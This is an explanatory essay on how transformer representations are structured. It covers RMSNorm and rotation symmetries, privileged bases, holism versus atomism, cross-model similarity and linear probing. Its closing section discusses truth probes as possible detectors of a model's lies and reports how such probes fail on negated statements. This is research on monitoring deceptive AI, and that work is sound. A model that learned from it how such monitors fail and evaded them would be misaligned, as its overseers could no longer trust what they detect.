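Most transformers normalise the activation vector, or bring it to a standard size, before each attention or feed-forward layer. Llama models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides the numbers in a vector by the square root of the average of their squares, then multiplies each by a learned factor. Ignoring the learned factors, (3, 4) is divided by 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result, so the layer that reads the normalised vector receives no information about the original length.

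Shifting every vector by the same amount does affect the output of RMSNorm. In the earlier table of animals and vehicles, adding 10 to the first number of every vector left all the distances unchanged. After RMSNorm, the original vectors for cat and car are 1.65 apart, but the shifted vectors are only 0.12 apart, because the shift makes them point in nearly the same direction. This would make cats and cars much harder for later layers to distinguish.

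GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's numbers from each of them. Adding 10 to every number in a vector therefore has no effect, but adding 10 to only one of them does. LayerNorm removes the effect of shifting the vectors in one direction out of thousands.

The units in the feed-forward part also depend on the actual values of their inputs, not just the differences between them. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Inputs of 1 and 3 give outputs of 1 and 3. If both inputs fall by 4, they are still 2 apart, but both outputs are zero. Many current models use smoother functions, but the same gap between inputs can still produce different gaps between outputs, depending on how far the inputs are from zero.

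Attention contains a second softmax. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and a key vector, then takes the dot products of the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. Softmax turns these scores into weights. Adding the same vector to every key just before the dot products adds the same number to all the scores for a given query, so the weights don't change. In this respect, keys are like unembedding vectors and queries are like the final activation vector. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that this doesn't hold for the calculation that produced the queries and keys. Shifting the activation vectors from which the head computes them will generally change its output.

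### Changing activations and weights together

All these shifts change the activations but not the weights. It is also possible to change the activations together with the weights that read and write them, so that the effects cancel and the result is a new description of the same computation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a joint change preserves a model's function but alters some quantity, that quantity is a property of the description, not of the model.

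The residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that in a network with RMSNorm, one can rotate or reflect this whole space without changing the model's output, provided that every matrix that writes to the stream applies the change and every matrix that reads from it undoes it. Rotations and reflections keep the length of a vector, so the normalisation divides by the same number as before. Networks with LayerNorm allow the same change once the subtraction of the average has been moved into the neighbouring weights. They used this to rotate models so that they could delete the least important dimensions, and Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on a set of tasks after losing up to 25% of its parameters.

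Queries and keys can be changed in more ways without affecting the attention scores. One can apply any invertible linear map to a head's queries and the matching inverse to its keys, such as doubling all the queries and halving all the keys. Many models rotate queries and keys to encode word order, which limits the maps that can be used. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that the only free rotations left in these models are those within separate pairs of coordinates, though *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that doubling and halving still works.

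| Vectors | Change that preserves the output | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding vectors | Adding one vector to all of them | Differences |
| Final activation vectors | Any invertible linear map, undone in the unembedding vectors | Parallel lines, zero point |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotation or reflection, undone in the weights | Distances, angles, lengths, zero point |
| Queries of one head, if no rotation encodes word order | Any invertible linear map, undone in the keys | Parallel lines, zero point |

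The angle between two queries therefore depends on how we choose to describe the model, but the angle between two vectors in the residual stream can be a property of the model itself. Whether it is depends on which models we count as the same. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes how to rescale the residual stream by a different factor at every layer and still compute the same function, but this requires an extra multiplication that standard transformers lack.

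A joint change can sometimes cancel a shift as well. GPT-J adds a learned constant to each token's score. In the example where (−2, 2) made "Paris" the top prediction, constants of 4 for "Warsaw", −2 for "Paris" and −2 for "banana" would restore the original scores of 7, 4 and −2. This doesn't work for a shift of the residual stream in a network with RMSNorm, because the shift changes the divisor by a different factor for each vector, and no fixed adjustment of the later weights can generally make up for that.

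### Privileged bases

A basis is a set of axes for describing a space, and the units of a network provide one. Researchers call a basis privileged if something about the network makes its axes special, so that single coordinates might be worth interpreting. The feed-forward units have a privileged basis because the network applies a function such as ReLU to each of them separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees onto the first axis, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) again, so rotation changes the computation. According to *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, treating each unit separately also encourages features to line up with single units.

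In real models, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any others, although nothing in the stream's design should make them stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, replaced LayerNorm in a 200-million-parameter model with a version of RMSNorm that has no preferred axes, and the extreme values remained. They then applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's prediction error hardly changed, which confirmed that the trained network doesn't need its particular axes.

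Next, they trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values now appeared along the axes the layers computed in instead of the stream's own. The researchers suspected that Adam, the usual training algorithm, was the cause because it adjusts the update size separately for each weight. Later work supports them. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, the privileged basis disappeared from a model with 12 million parameters when simpler gradient descent replaced Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) almost eliminated the extreme values with a version of Adam that works along rotated axes.

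An unusually large coordinate in the residual stream may therefore reflect how developers trained a model more than anything the model represents. This weakens one simple argument for positive content, that a unit with unusually large values must represent something. This problem doesn't affect features that correspond to directions, because a direction rotates along with everything else and the weights can still read it.

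### Arbitrary coordinates and content

The claim that only relative positions matter is false for a transformer as a whole. It holds for the unembedding vectors, and for an attention head's keys when they are compared with a query, but the zero point of activation vectors affects what the model does. Wolfendale's remark that only relative values matter in Word2Vec needs a similar restriction. Word2Vec takes dot products between word vectors and a second set of vectors for neighbouring words. Rotating both sets together has no effect, but shifting all the word vectors by the same amount would change the predictions.

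A defender could adopt the weaker premise that only relations matter, whether or not they are differences. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) propose describing the vectors in a text by the dot products between all pairs of them, which stay the same under any rotation. For cat at (1, 1) and dog at (2, 1), the dot product is 3. But the full list also includes each vector's dot product with itself, which is its squared length measured from zero (2 for cat and 5 for dog). The distance between cat and dog can be calculated from this list, since its square is 2 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 1, but the lengths cannot be calculated from the distance alone. François and Ravera also accept that LayerNorm, learned constants and nonlinear units reduce the freedom to rotate a real transformer.

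The defender might correctly answer that a vector's length is also a difference, between the vector and zero, but the zero vector is not another concept in the system, as dog is for cat. An atomist can accept this contrast, just as they can accept the one between smoke and clear air. The identity claim could still be true, as it was for the university grades.

The freedom to choose coordinates can't settle whether only relative positions matter. The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, for example, but a body would still have a temperature if there were no other bodies to compare it with. Converting both a thermostat's readings and its setting from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so that a setting of 20 becomes 68, changes only the description, and the heating works as before. Converting only the readings changes what the thermostat does, because a room at freezing point then reads 32, which is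 above the setting of 20, and the heating stays off.

Voltage is a better analogy for the unembedding vectors, because only differences in voltage have effects. But a voltage difference can still carry content that isn't differential. An electronic thermometer may register a room's temperature as a voltage between two wires. Raising the voltage of both wires by the same amount would not change the reading, yet the reading represents the temperature of that room, not a contrast with what other thermometers represent.

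## Whether relations alone identify a representation

The second premise of the argument for the differential claim is that relations among representations determine what each of them represents. This might be true even though the zero point of activation vectors affects what a model does. The premise could mean that relations are enough to match a vector in one model with its counterpart in another, or that they are enough to show what both vectors are about. Experiments give considerable support to the claim about matching, but the claim about content is harder to defend.

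### Comparing two semantic spaces

In the late 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a brain or neural network represents things by positions in a space with one dimension for each neuron or unit. In this theory, called state-space semantics, two concepts are similar if their positions are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness within one space gives no way to compare two spaces. Two people have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so comparing their concepts would first require knowing which dimensions of the two spaces have the same meaning, and sameness of meaning was what the theory had to explain.

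Laakso and Cottrell replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and at greater length in 2000, that there is no need to match the dimensions. Their method compares the distances among one network's points with the distances among the other's. Suppose that in one network red is a distance of 1 from orange and 4 from blue, and orange is 3.5 from blue. If the same distances in another network are 2, 8 and 7, the two sets correlate perfectly, even if one network has three units and the other has ten.

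They tested the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The input was measurements of each sample's light at different wavelengths, which the researchers wrote in four different codes to imitate the different eyes of different species. Each network had three hidden units between its input and output. Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights had very similar distances among the samples, with correlations above 0.87 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations between networks that used different codes were above 0.8 for three of the codes. They were somewhat lower with the fourth code, which only numbered the samples in order.

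In a second experiment, the networks had between 3 and 10 hidden units, and the distances in those that used the same code still had an average correlation of about 0.93. These distances did not simply reproduce those among the inputs, with which their average correlations were only 0.23 to 0.33. However, every network learned the same five categories, which made similar arrangements more likely. Between networks with different codes, the correlation fell to about 0.3, probably because training was shorter in this experiment.

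Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that this method compares neural states, not meanings, and that states in matching positions need not have the same content. In one of their examples, one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's semantic space has an extra dimension, and Fodor and Lepore saw no principled way to say how similar the two people's concepts of Nebraska are.

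They also asked what gives the dimensions their meaning. By their account, Churchland's answer was that a dimension for redness is about red because of its causal relations to red things. They argued that a representation of dogs could then get its content from its causal relations to dogs, and its position among other representations would not matter. A holist can avoid this argument by relying on the distances between representations, which don't depend on the choice of dimensions. But the holist then has to explain what connects the whole arrangement to colours or dogs, since the distances alone don't.

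Neuroscientists later developed Laakso and Cottrell's method into representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances among brain states or network activations for one set of stimuli. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues used this method to show that systems can have similar distances while responding to different properties. They trained networks on pictures in which a single pixel indicated the category, and the networks could not classify pictures without that pixel. With suitably chosen pixels, the distances among these networks' activations resembled those in a visual area of the macaque brain as closely as the distances in normally trained networks did.

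Dujmović and colleagues also found that the resemblance was low for pictures without the pixel. Distances among a limited set of stimuli can therefore suggest the wrong content, but a wider set may correct the mistake. This is a problem for inferring content from a few dozen distances, but less of a problem for a holist who considers the whole system.

### Stability when the texts change

Relying on the whole system leads to a different problem. If the meaning of a word depends on its relations to all other words, then learning one new word changes the meaning of every word a person knows. No two people would mean the same thing by a word, because no two people have exactly the same vocabulary. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) replied in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* by separating two kinds of change. Absolute instability is change in the positions of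 vectors, and differential instability is change in their positions relative to one another. They argued that only differential instability could threaten communication, and that language models have little of the harmful sort.

They first built a simple model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. The vector for each word counted how often other words appeared within ten words of it. They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and compared the results. Stein used "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway used it 3 times. The nine words nearest to "know", from "understand" to "say", stayed the same and in the same order. But Stein used "glass" twice and Hemingway used it five times, in a story set in a café. All nine of its nearest words changed, from a list headed by "chandeliers" and "prisms" to one headed by "saucer" and "waiter".

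The larger test trained Word2Vec on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, with and without the 21 million words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The ten nearest words to "can" were the same in both models, and only "tend" and "allows" changed places. "Atomism" appeared 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, yet seven of its ten nearest words were the same in both models. Word2Vec gives somewhat different results each time it runs on the same texts, so adding the encyclopedia may not have caused all of the changes.

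The order of a word's neighbours was mostly what stayed stable in these models. Adding the Hemingway story raised the similarity between "know" and "understand" from 0.95231 to 0.95284. This is a change in a relation between two words, though Grindrod and colleagues treat it as a change in absolute position. A holist who says that exact similarities determine meaning would therefore still face the instability objection. Saying that only the neighbours matter gives the holist a better answer, but it requires a reason for ignoring the rest.

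Grindrod and colleagues also accept that two people may communicate successfully when their meanings are only similar. Fodor and Lepore had argued that similarity can't always replace sameness. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his condition is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. This is a good objection to a theory that explains truth by similarity of meaning, but it does not show that people need identical meanings to understand each other.

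Stine and Deitrick (2025) express the differential view as a formula in *The Differential Meaning of Models*. For a set of symbols s₁ to sₙ, with a representation R and a measure of distance d, the meaning of the set is the collection of distances d(R(sᵢ), R(sⱼ)) between each pair of different symbols. Changing the measure can change the meaning, so they describe d as part of the interpretation. The formula also assumes that we already know which vector belongs to which symbol. Laakso and Cottrell made the same assumption about their colour samples, as did Grindrod and colleagues about their words. With labelled vectors, we can ask whether "know" has the same relations in two models. The second premise requires more, because we would have to tell from the relations alone which vector belongs to "know".

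### Neighbours and distances in separately trained models

Moschella and colleagues put shared relations to practical use in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They chose reference items, called anchors, and replaced each vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the earlier example of two models with the same predictions, the first model had cat at (1, 1), dog at (2, 1) and car at (1, 3). With dog and car as anchors, cat becomes (0.95, 0.89). Rotating or rescaling the whole space leaves these numbers the same. Using these lists, the researchers could join the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training.

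The method assumes that both networks have vectors for the same anchors and that their spaces differ mainly in rotation and scale. The second model in that example stretches one axis, so cat would become (0.99, 0.89) even though the predictions are the same. Whether real networks differ in this way depends on how they learn.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed more broadly that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks train on images and others on text. To test this, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. The overlap grew with the ability of the language model but reached only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical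 neighbours. If the spaces were unrelated, the expected overlap would be k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 items. The models therefore shared many more neighbours than chance would produce, but most of their neighbours were different.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the evidence for convergence came from flaws in the measurements. Measures that use all the distances or correlations at once can give unrelated networks a positive score, and this score grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 1,024 for two 32-layer networks, so deeper networks have more chances of getting a high score by luck.

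Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects. They shuffled the items in one network, so that pictures no longer lined up with their own captions, and repeated the comparison. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared from the global measures. Items still tended to have the same neighbours in different networks, but the distances between neighbours did not match.

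*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between connections and distances, not between local and global structure. For each model, the paper computes the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. More capable vision and language models shared more of these links, so their agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours.

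The agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the links to have matching lengths. But their standards were very strict. A shared link that is 10% longer in one model than the other keeps 91% of its weight on their tolerant setting, but less than 0.01% on the moderate one. Low scores on the stricter settings therefore rule out nearly equal distances but not roughly similar ones. Shi, Han and colleagues also showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove a global trend, so the question of global convergence remains open.

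Language models from the same family often resemble each other more closely than models from different families do. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared the cosine similarities among the vectors for the same 20,000 tokens in models of different sizes. The similarities correlated strongly across GPT-2 models and most Llama 3 models, but only weakly across Gemma 2 models. In the Llama 3 models with separate embedding and unembedding vectors, only the unembedding vectors matched well.

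Lee and colleagues also found tokens whose relations to their neighbours did not match at all. These tokens may never have appeared in the training texts, leaving their vectors at their random starting values. If so, shared relations come from training and not just from the design of the network. An atomist can again point to the shared world that the training texts describe.

### Number concepts and changes of context

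Within a single model, concepts can also change position while the relations among them stay much the same. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) examined representations of the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums and other tasks. Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra mathematical training, represented the numbers in largely separate parts of its representation space for most tasks. The main directions for one task typically accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the representations for another.

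The arrangement of the nine numbers was nevertheless very similar across tasks. The researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled one task's arrangement to fit another's, then measured the remaining mismatch. It averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. A second measure, the correlation between the best-matching directions in two tasks, was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. This is weaker evidence, because searching for the best-matching directions tends to produce high correlations when there are few examples.

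Hu and colleagues concluded that the tasks share the relations between concepts, not the concepts themselves. But their results also fit an atomist explanation, since an atomist would expect stable relations too. They found that magnitude had its own direction, almost at right angles (88.8 degrees) to the direction that separates odd from even numbers. If each number has its own amount of magnitude, the relations between numbers follow from those amounts, just as who is taller than whom follows from each person's height.

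Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, extended this work to 23 models from six families. They put words into prompts about, for example, a concept's category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They then measured how similar the relations among words were in different models, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a method that avoids inflated scores for small samples. Most of the pairs they compared scored above 0.7 at matching depths. The scores were clearly lower when they scrambled the prompts or compared the models with Word2Vec, so the shared structure does not come only from which words tend to occur together.

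Each prompt moved words in different directions and by different amounts, but these movements had a structure that was shared across models. For example, if a prompt moved "piano" in much the same way as "violin" in Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers would predict the movement of "piano" in Llama-3.1-8B mainly from the movement of "violin" in that model. They used 80% of about 1,000 words to predict the movements of the rest, and did much better than with shuffled relations. The more capable a model was, the more closely its movements matched those in the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested. The closeness of this match had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.31 with model size.

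These findings favour a version of holism in which a concept can remain the same concept when context moves it, because its relations to other concepts stay similar. They don't show that these relations alone identify the concept, since the predictions depended on knowing which vector represented "piano" in each model.

### Matching vectors without labels

Jha, Zhang and colleagues removed this help in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Their method, vec2vec, translates between text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. It uses a large collection of vectors from each model, without the passages or any known pairs between the collections. It learns to translate both collections into a shared space and from there into either model's space. Training pushes the translated vectors to be hard to tell apart from real vectors of the target model, to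 keep their relations to one another, and to return close to their starting points when translated back.

The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the vectors that the target model produced for the same passages. For some pairs of models, the researchers could match more than 8,000 shuffled vectors without a mistake. This matching result is the strongest evidence that relations are enough for matching, because the system was trained without any examples of matching vectors.

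The result also helps make sense of Musil's claim, in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), that a single word vector has no significance outside its model. An observer could learn very little from a single vector from an unknown model, but could match the shape of a large collection of vectors with the shape of another collection. The matching requires the two collections to come from similar kinds of text. If one came from medical records and the other from football reports, the best fit between their shapes might pair the wrong vectors.

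Matching the vectors of two models does not alone show what the vectors are about. Someone might learn to translate perfectly between two languages without understanding either. An observer can interpret a vector from an unfamiliar model by translating it into a vector from a familiar model, but only because they know which texts produce that model's vectors.

### Which point is Monday

Matching by shape can also fail if the shape is symmetrical. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. If the days were evenly spaced around a perfect circle, rotating it by one day would move Monday to Tuesday's place, Tuesday to Wednesday's and so on, but all the distances between days would stay the same.

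Reversing the order of the days would also preserve the distances. An observer who knows that the points stand for the days in order could use the distances to tell which points are next to each other, but any of the seven points could be Monday, and the days could run in either direction. That leaves 14 of the 5,040 ways to assign seven names to seven points.

Irregular spacing can remove the ambiguity. If Saturday and Sunday were closer together than any other two days, no rotation would preserve the distances, but one reflection still would. It swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday, and leaves Wednesday in place. If the gap between Sunday and Monday were also wider than the gap between Friday and Saturday, this reflection would not preserve the distances either. An observer could then match all seven days with the days in another model that had the same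 irregularities. But to identify a point as Monday, the observer would also need to know that the two closest points were the weekend.

Number concepts have a similar irregularity. If the numbers 1 to 9 lay at equal intervals along a line, reversing the line would preserve all the distances, so the distances alone would not distinguish 1 from 9. Hu and colleagues found that in BERT, an older language model from Google, smaller numbers were less similar to each other than larger numbers the same interval apart. The distance from 1 to 2 is therefore greater than the distance from 8 to 9, so an observer can tell which end of the line is which.

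Relations to other concepts can also help identify the days. Sunday might be closer than the other days to "church", and Friday closer to "payday". If the observer doesn't yet know which vectors represent "church" and "payday", those have to be identified too. But rotating the days would change some distances unless many other concepts moved as well, and a vocabulary of many thousands of words is unlikely to have an exact symmetry of this kind. That would help explain why vec2vec can match whole collections of vectors even if a small group of them forms a nearly regular circle.

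The connections between the circle and the model's inputs and outputs distinguish the seven points, even if all the distances on the circle are the same. The token "Monday" in a text moves the activation vector towards one point on the circle, and an activation vector at that point can raise the score of the token "Monday". If we rotated the points without changing the weights that connect them to tokens, the model would output "Tuesday" where it had output "Monday". A holist might reply that in a perfectly regular circle with no other relations, no point would represent Monday in particular. This is consistent, but it leaves out the connections to inputs and outputs.

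An unembedding vector is the vector for "Monday" rather than "Tuesday" because the model outputs "Monday" when that vector gets the highest score. A holist could count this connection as another relation inside the model, since the unembedding vector is one of the model's vectors, but it links the vector to a token rather than contrasting it with another vector. Whether the token is about an actual day is a question of grounding.

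### Newman's objection

Another objection applies even to structures with no symmetry. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the physical world behind their perceptions. They can know how its parts are arranged, but not what the parts or the relations between them are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that people would then know almost nothing about that world, because any collection of things can have a given structure if it contains the right number of them.

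A small example illustrates Newman's point. Suppose that Ann is the parent of Ben and Cath, and that Cath is the parent of Dan. If we remove the names and the word "parent", we are left with four things and a relation that holds from one of them to two others, and from one of those two to the fourth. We can number any four pebbles from 1 to 4 and define a relation that holds only from pebble 1 to pebbles 2 and 3, and from pebble 3 to pebble 4. The pebbles then have the same structure as the family. This relation is artificial, but in logic any list of ordered pairs is a relation. So saying only that four things stand in some relation with this structure tells us no more than that there are four of them. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that the objection was correct.

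The usual way to avoid the objection is to say which relations count. Parenthood, which gives the family its structure, would count, and the written list that gives the pebbles theirs would not. But parenthood has a nature of its own, so anyone who specifies it is no longer describing structure alone.

The same problem arises for the claim that seven vectors represent the days of the week because they have the same structure as the week. Seven mugs in a cupboard also have that structure if any list of pairs of mugs counts as a relation. The claim becomes informative if it specifies that a distance between the vectors, or another relation that affects what the model does, corresponds to the relation of one day following another. The mugs then don't represent the days unless someone arranges them in a circle and uses their positions to keep track of the days.

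Even then, the shape doesn't show that the vectors represent days. The seven letter names of musical notes, A to G, also repeat in a cycle, and a regular circle of seven points fits them just as well. As with the unlabelled map of Spain, relations among a model's vectors can identify the vector for Monday only once something else determines that the circle stands for the week. If the circle is regular, something else must also determine where the week begins and which way it runs.

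## Probing: what a boundary between two classes shows

The distances between seven evenly spaced points on a circle don't show which point is Monday. Researchers who use probes avoid this problem because they choose the texts and already know which ones are about Monday, but they also need texts about something else for comparison. The third premise of the argument for the differential claim, that interpretability tools recover only contrasts, is therefore true of probes. But it supports the differential claim only if the contrast is a property of the model and not just of the method.

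### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They run the statements through the model and save each one's activation vector at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, because only that position can receive information from the whole statement. They then fit a simple classifier to the vectors and labels. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a linear probe of the form

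p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector of one statement, μ is the average vector of all the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector. The function σ turns the score into a probability that the statement is true. If μ is (1, 1) and w is (2, −1), a statement at (2, 0) scores 3 and gets a probability of 95%, while one at (0, 1) scores −2 and gets 12%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities are as close as possible to the labels. With a threshold of 50%, the boundary between the classes runs through the points that score zero. The probe's truth direction is w, which is at right angles to this boundary.

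The last step is to test the probe on new statements. For simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements and tested on another 478. The test is essential because each vector had 4,096 numbers, which gave the probe more weights than training statements, and such a probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones.

A simpler method averages the activation vectors in each class and subtracts one average from the other:

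v = μ₊ − μ₋.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a typical difference-in-means probe, which uses 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each concept and sets the threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores.

The difference in means and a trained probe can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose true statements of average length lie at (1, 0), false ones lie at (−1, 0), and a statement's length moves its vector along (1, 1). If length is unrelated to truth in the data, the difference in means is (2, 0), which depends only on the first number. But a long false statement might lie at (−1, 0) + (2, 2) = (1, 2), which has the same first number as a true statement of average length. A trained probe can do better with the weights (1, −1), which cancel the effect of length and give −1 for the long false statement and 1 for the true one.

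*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first direction a pattern, because activations move along it when the concept changes, and the second a filter, because it is the easiest way to read the concept. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain that the two coincide if the model represents other features at right angles to the concept's direction, which is not true of length in this example. Truth moves the vector along (2, 0) whatever length does, so only the filter depends on length here. A holist could therefore cite this example as evidence that the direction for reading a concept depends on the model's other features, but not that the direction in which the concept moves the activations does.

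Neither method depends on the zero point. Adding the same vector to all the activations shifts both class averages equally, so their difference stays the same, and the linear probe subtracts μ, which removes the shift. But the tests of the first premise showed that the same shift would generally change what a transformer does. Probes are therefore unaffected by something that affects the model, so their dependence on contrasts can't show that the model contains only contrasts.

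### Three directions for cat

The choice of contrast class can change a direction completely. Suppose the average activation vectors are (2, 2) for texts about cats, (2, 0) for dogs and (−2, 2) for cars. The direction from dog to cat is (0, 2), and the direction from car to cat is (4, 0). Both could be called the cat direction, but they are at right angles. Subtracting the average of all three vectors, (2/3, 4/3), from the cat vector gives a third direction, (4/3, 2/3). The table shows the dot product of each direction with each vector.

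| Direction | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| From dog to cat, (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| From car to cat, (4, 0) | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| From the average to cat, (4/3, 2/3) | 4 | 2.67 | −1.33 |

A probe built from dogs and cats would classify cars as cats, and one built from cars and cats would classify dogs as cats. Only the third direction separates cats from both, for example with a threshold of 3. This direction is one third of the sum of the other two, so it combines both contrasts. It also depends on the balance of the data. If the texts without cats had nine about dogs for every one about cars, the difference in means would be (0.4, 1.8), close to the dog-to-cat direction. With the proportions reversed, it would be (3.6, 0.2).

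All three directions end at the vector for cat, (2, 2), and differ only in where they start. A researcher who had only texts about cats and cars might call (4, 0) the cat direction, but "animal" would describe it better, since dogs score just as high on it.

In this example, the model computes the three vectors and the researcher subtracts one from another. The contrast would also belong to the model if a later unit used one of the resulting directions, perhaps to choose between "purr" and "bark" as the next word. A probe cannot show whether such a unit exists.

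### Truth probes and negation

Truth looks better suited to probing than cats because it seems to have only one contrast class, falsehood. Researchers also have a practical reason to study it, since a reliable truth probe might detect a model's lies.

Azaria and Mitchell reported promising results with supervised truth probes in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the method on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. They trained each probe on six topics and tested it on a seventh, and accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions of these facts, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to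 between 53% and 60%.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to find truth without using any labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements and looks for a probe that minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements in a pair. The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives both statements 50%. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01, but 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%, although the figure for GPT-J was only 62.1%.

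Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied these conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. This was effectively chance, because the method doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", so 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probes had mostly learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had normalised the two groups of vectors separately to prevent this.

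They argued that the problem goes beyond negation. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, also equals one. A probe for that property would therefore satisfy the first condition as well as a probe for truth would. Supervised probes have a similar problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and such statements also tend to be easy to verify or common in textbooks.

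Schouten and Bloem found another way the method creates the contrast. The second term of the formula pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Since researchers build the pairs to differ in one respect, that difference is often among the largest sources of variation in the data. On Llama-2-7b, the method's average accuracy was 99% for statements about cities but 54% for one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The high score for cities is still evidence that the model's activations differ between true and false statements about cities, because no choice of pairs could have produced it without that difference.

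### More than one truth-related direction

Later research explained why probes fail on negations. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reported two truth-related directions. One points from false to true for all statements. The other, which is sensitive to polarity, points from false to true for statements without a negation but from true to false for statements with one. In the invented example below, the first number is the general truth part and the second is the polarity-sensitive part, which is strong in an early layer and weaker in a later one.

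| Statement | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| True, no negation | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) |
| False, no negation | (−1, −2) | (−1, −0.5) |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | (1, −0.5) |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0.5) |

In the early layer, the difference in means for the statements without negations is (2, 4). This direction gives true negated statements a score of −6 and false ones 6, so it classifies every negated statement wrongly. In the later layer, the direction is (2, 1), which gives true negated statements 1.5 and false ones −1.5, so it classifies them all correctly. Using all four kinds of statement gives (2, 0) in both layers.

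Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple statements about cities scored almost 1 on similar statements but close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negations.

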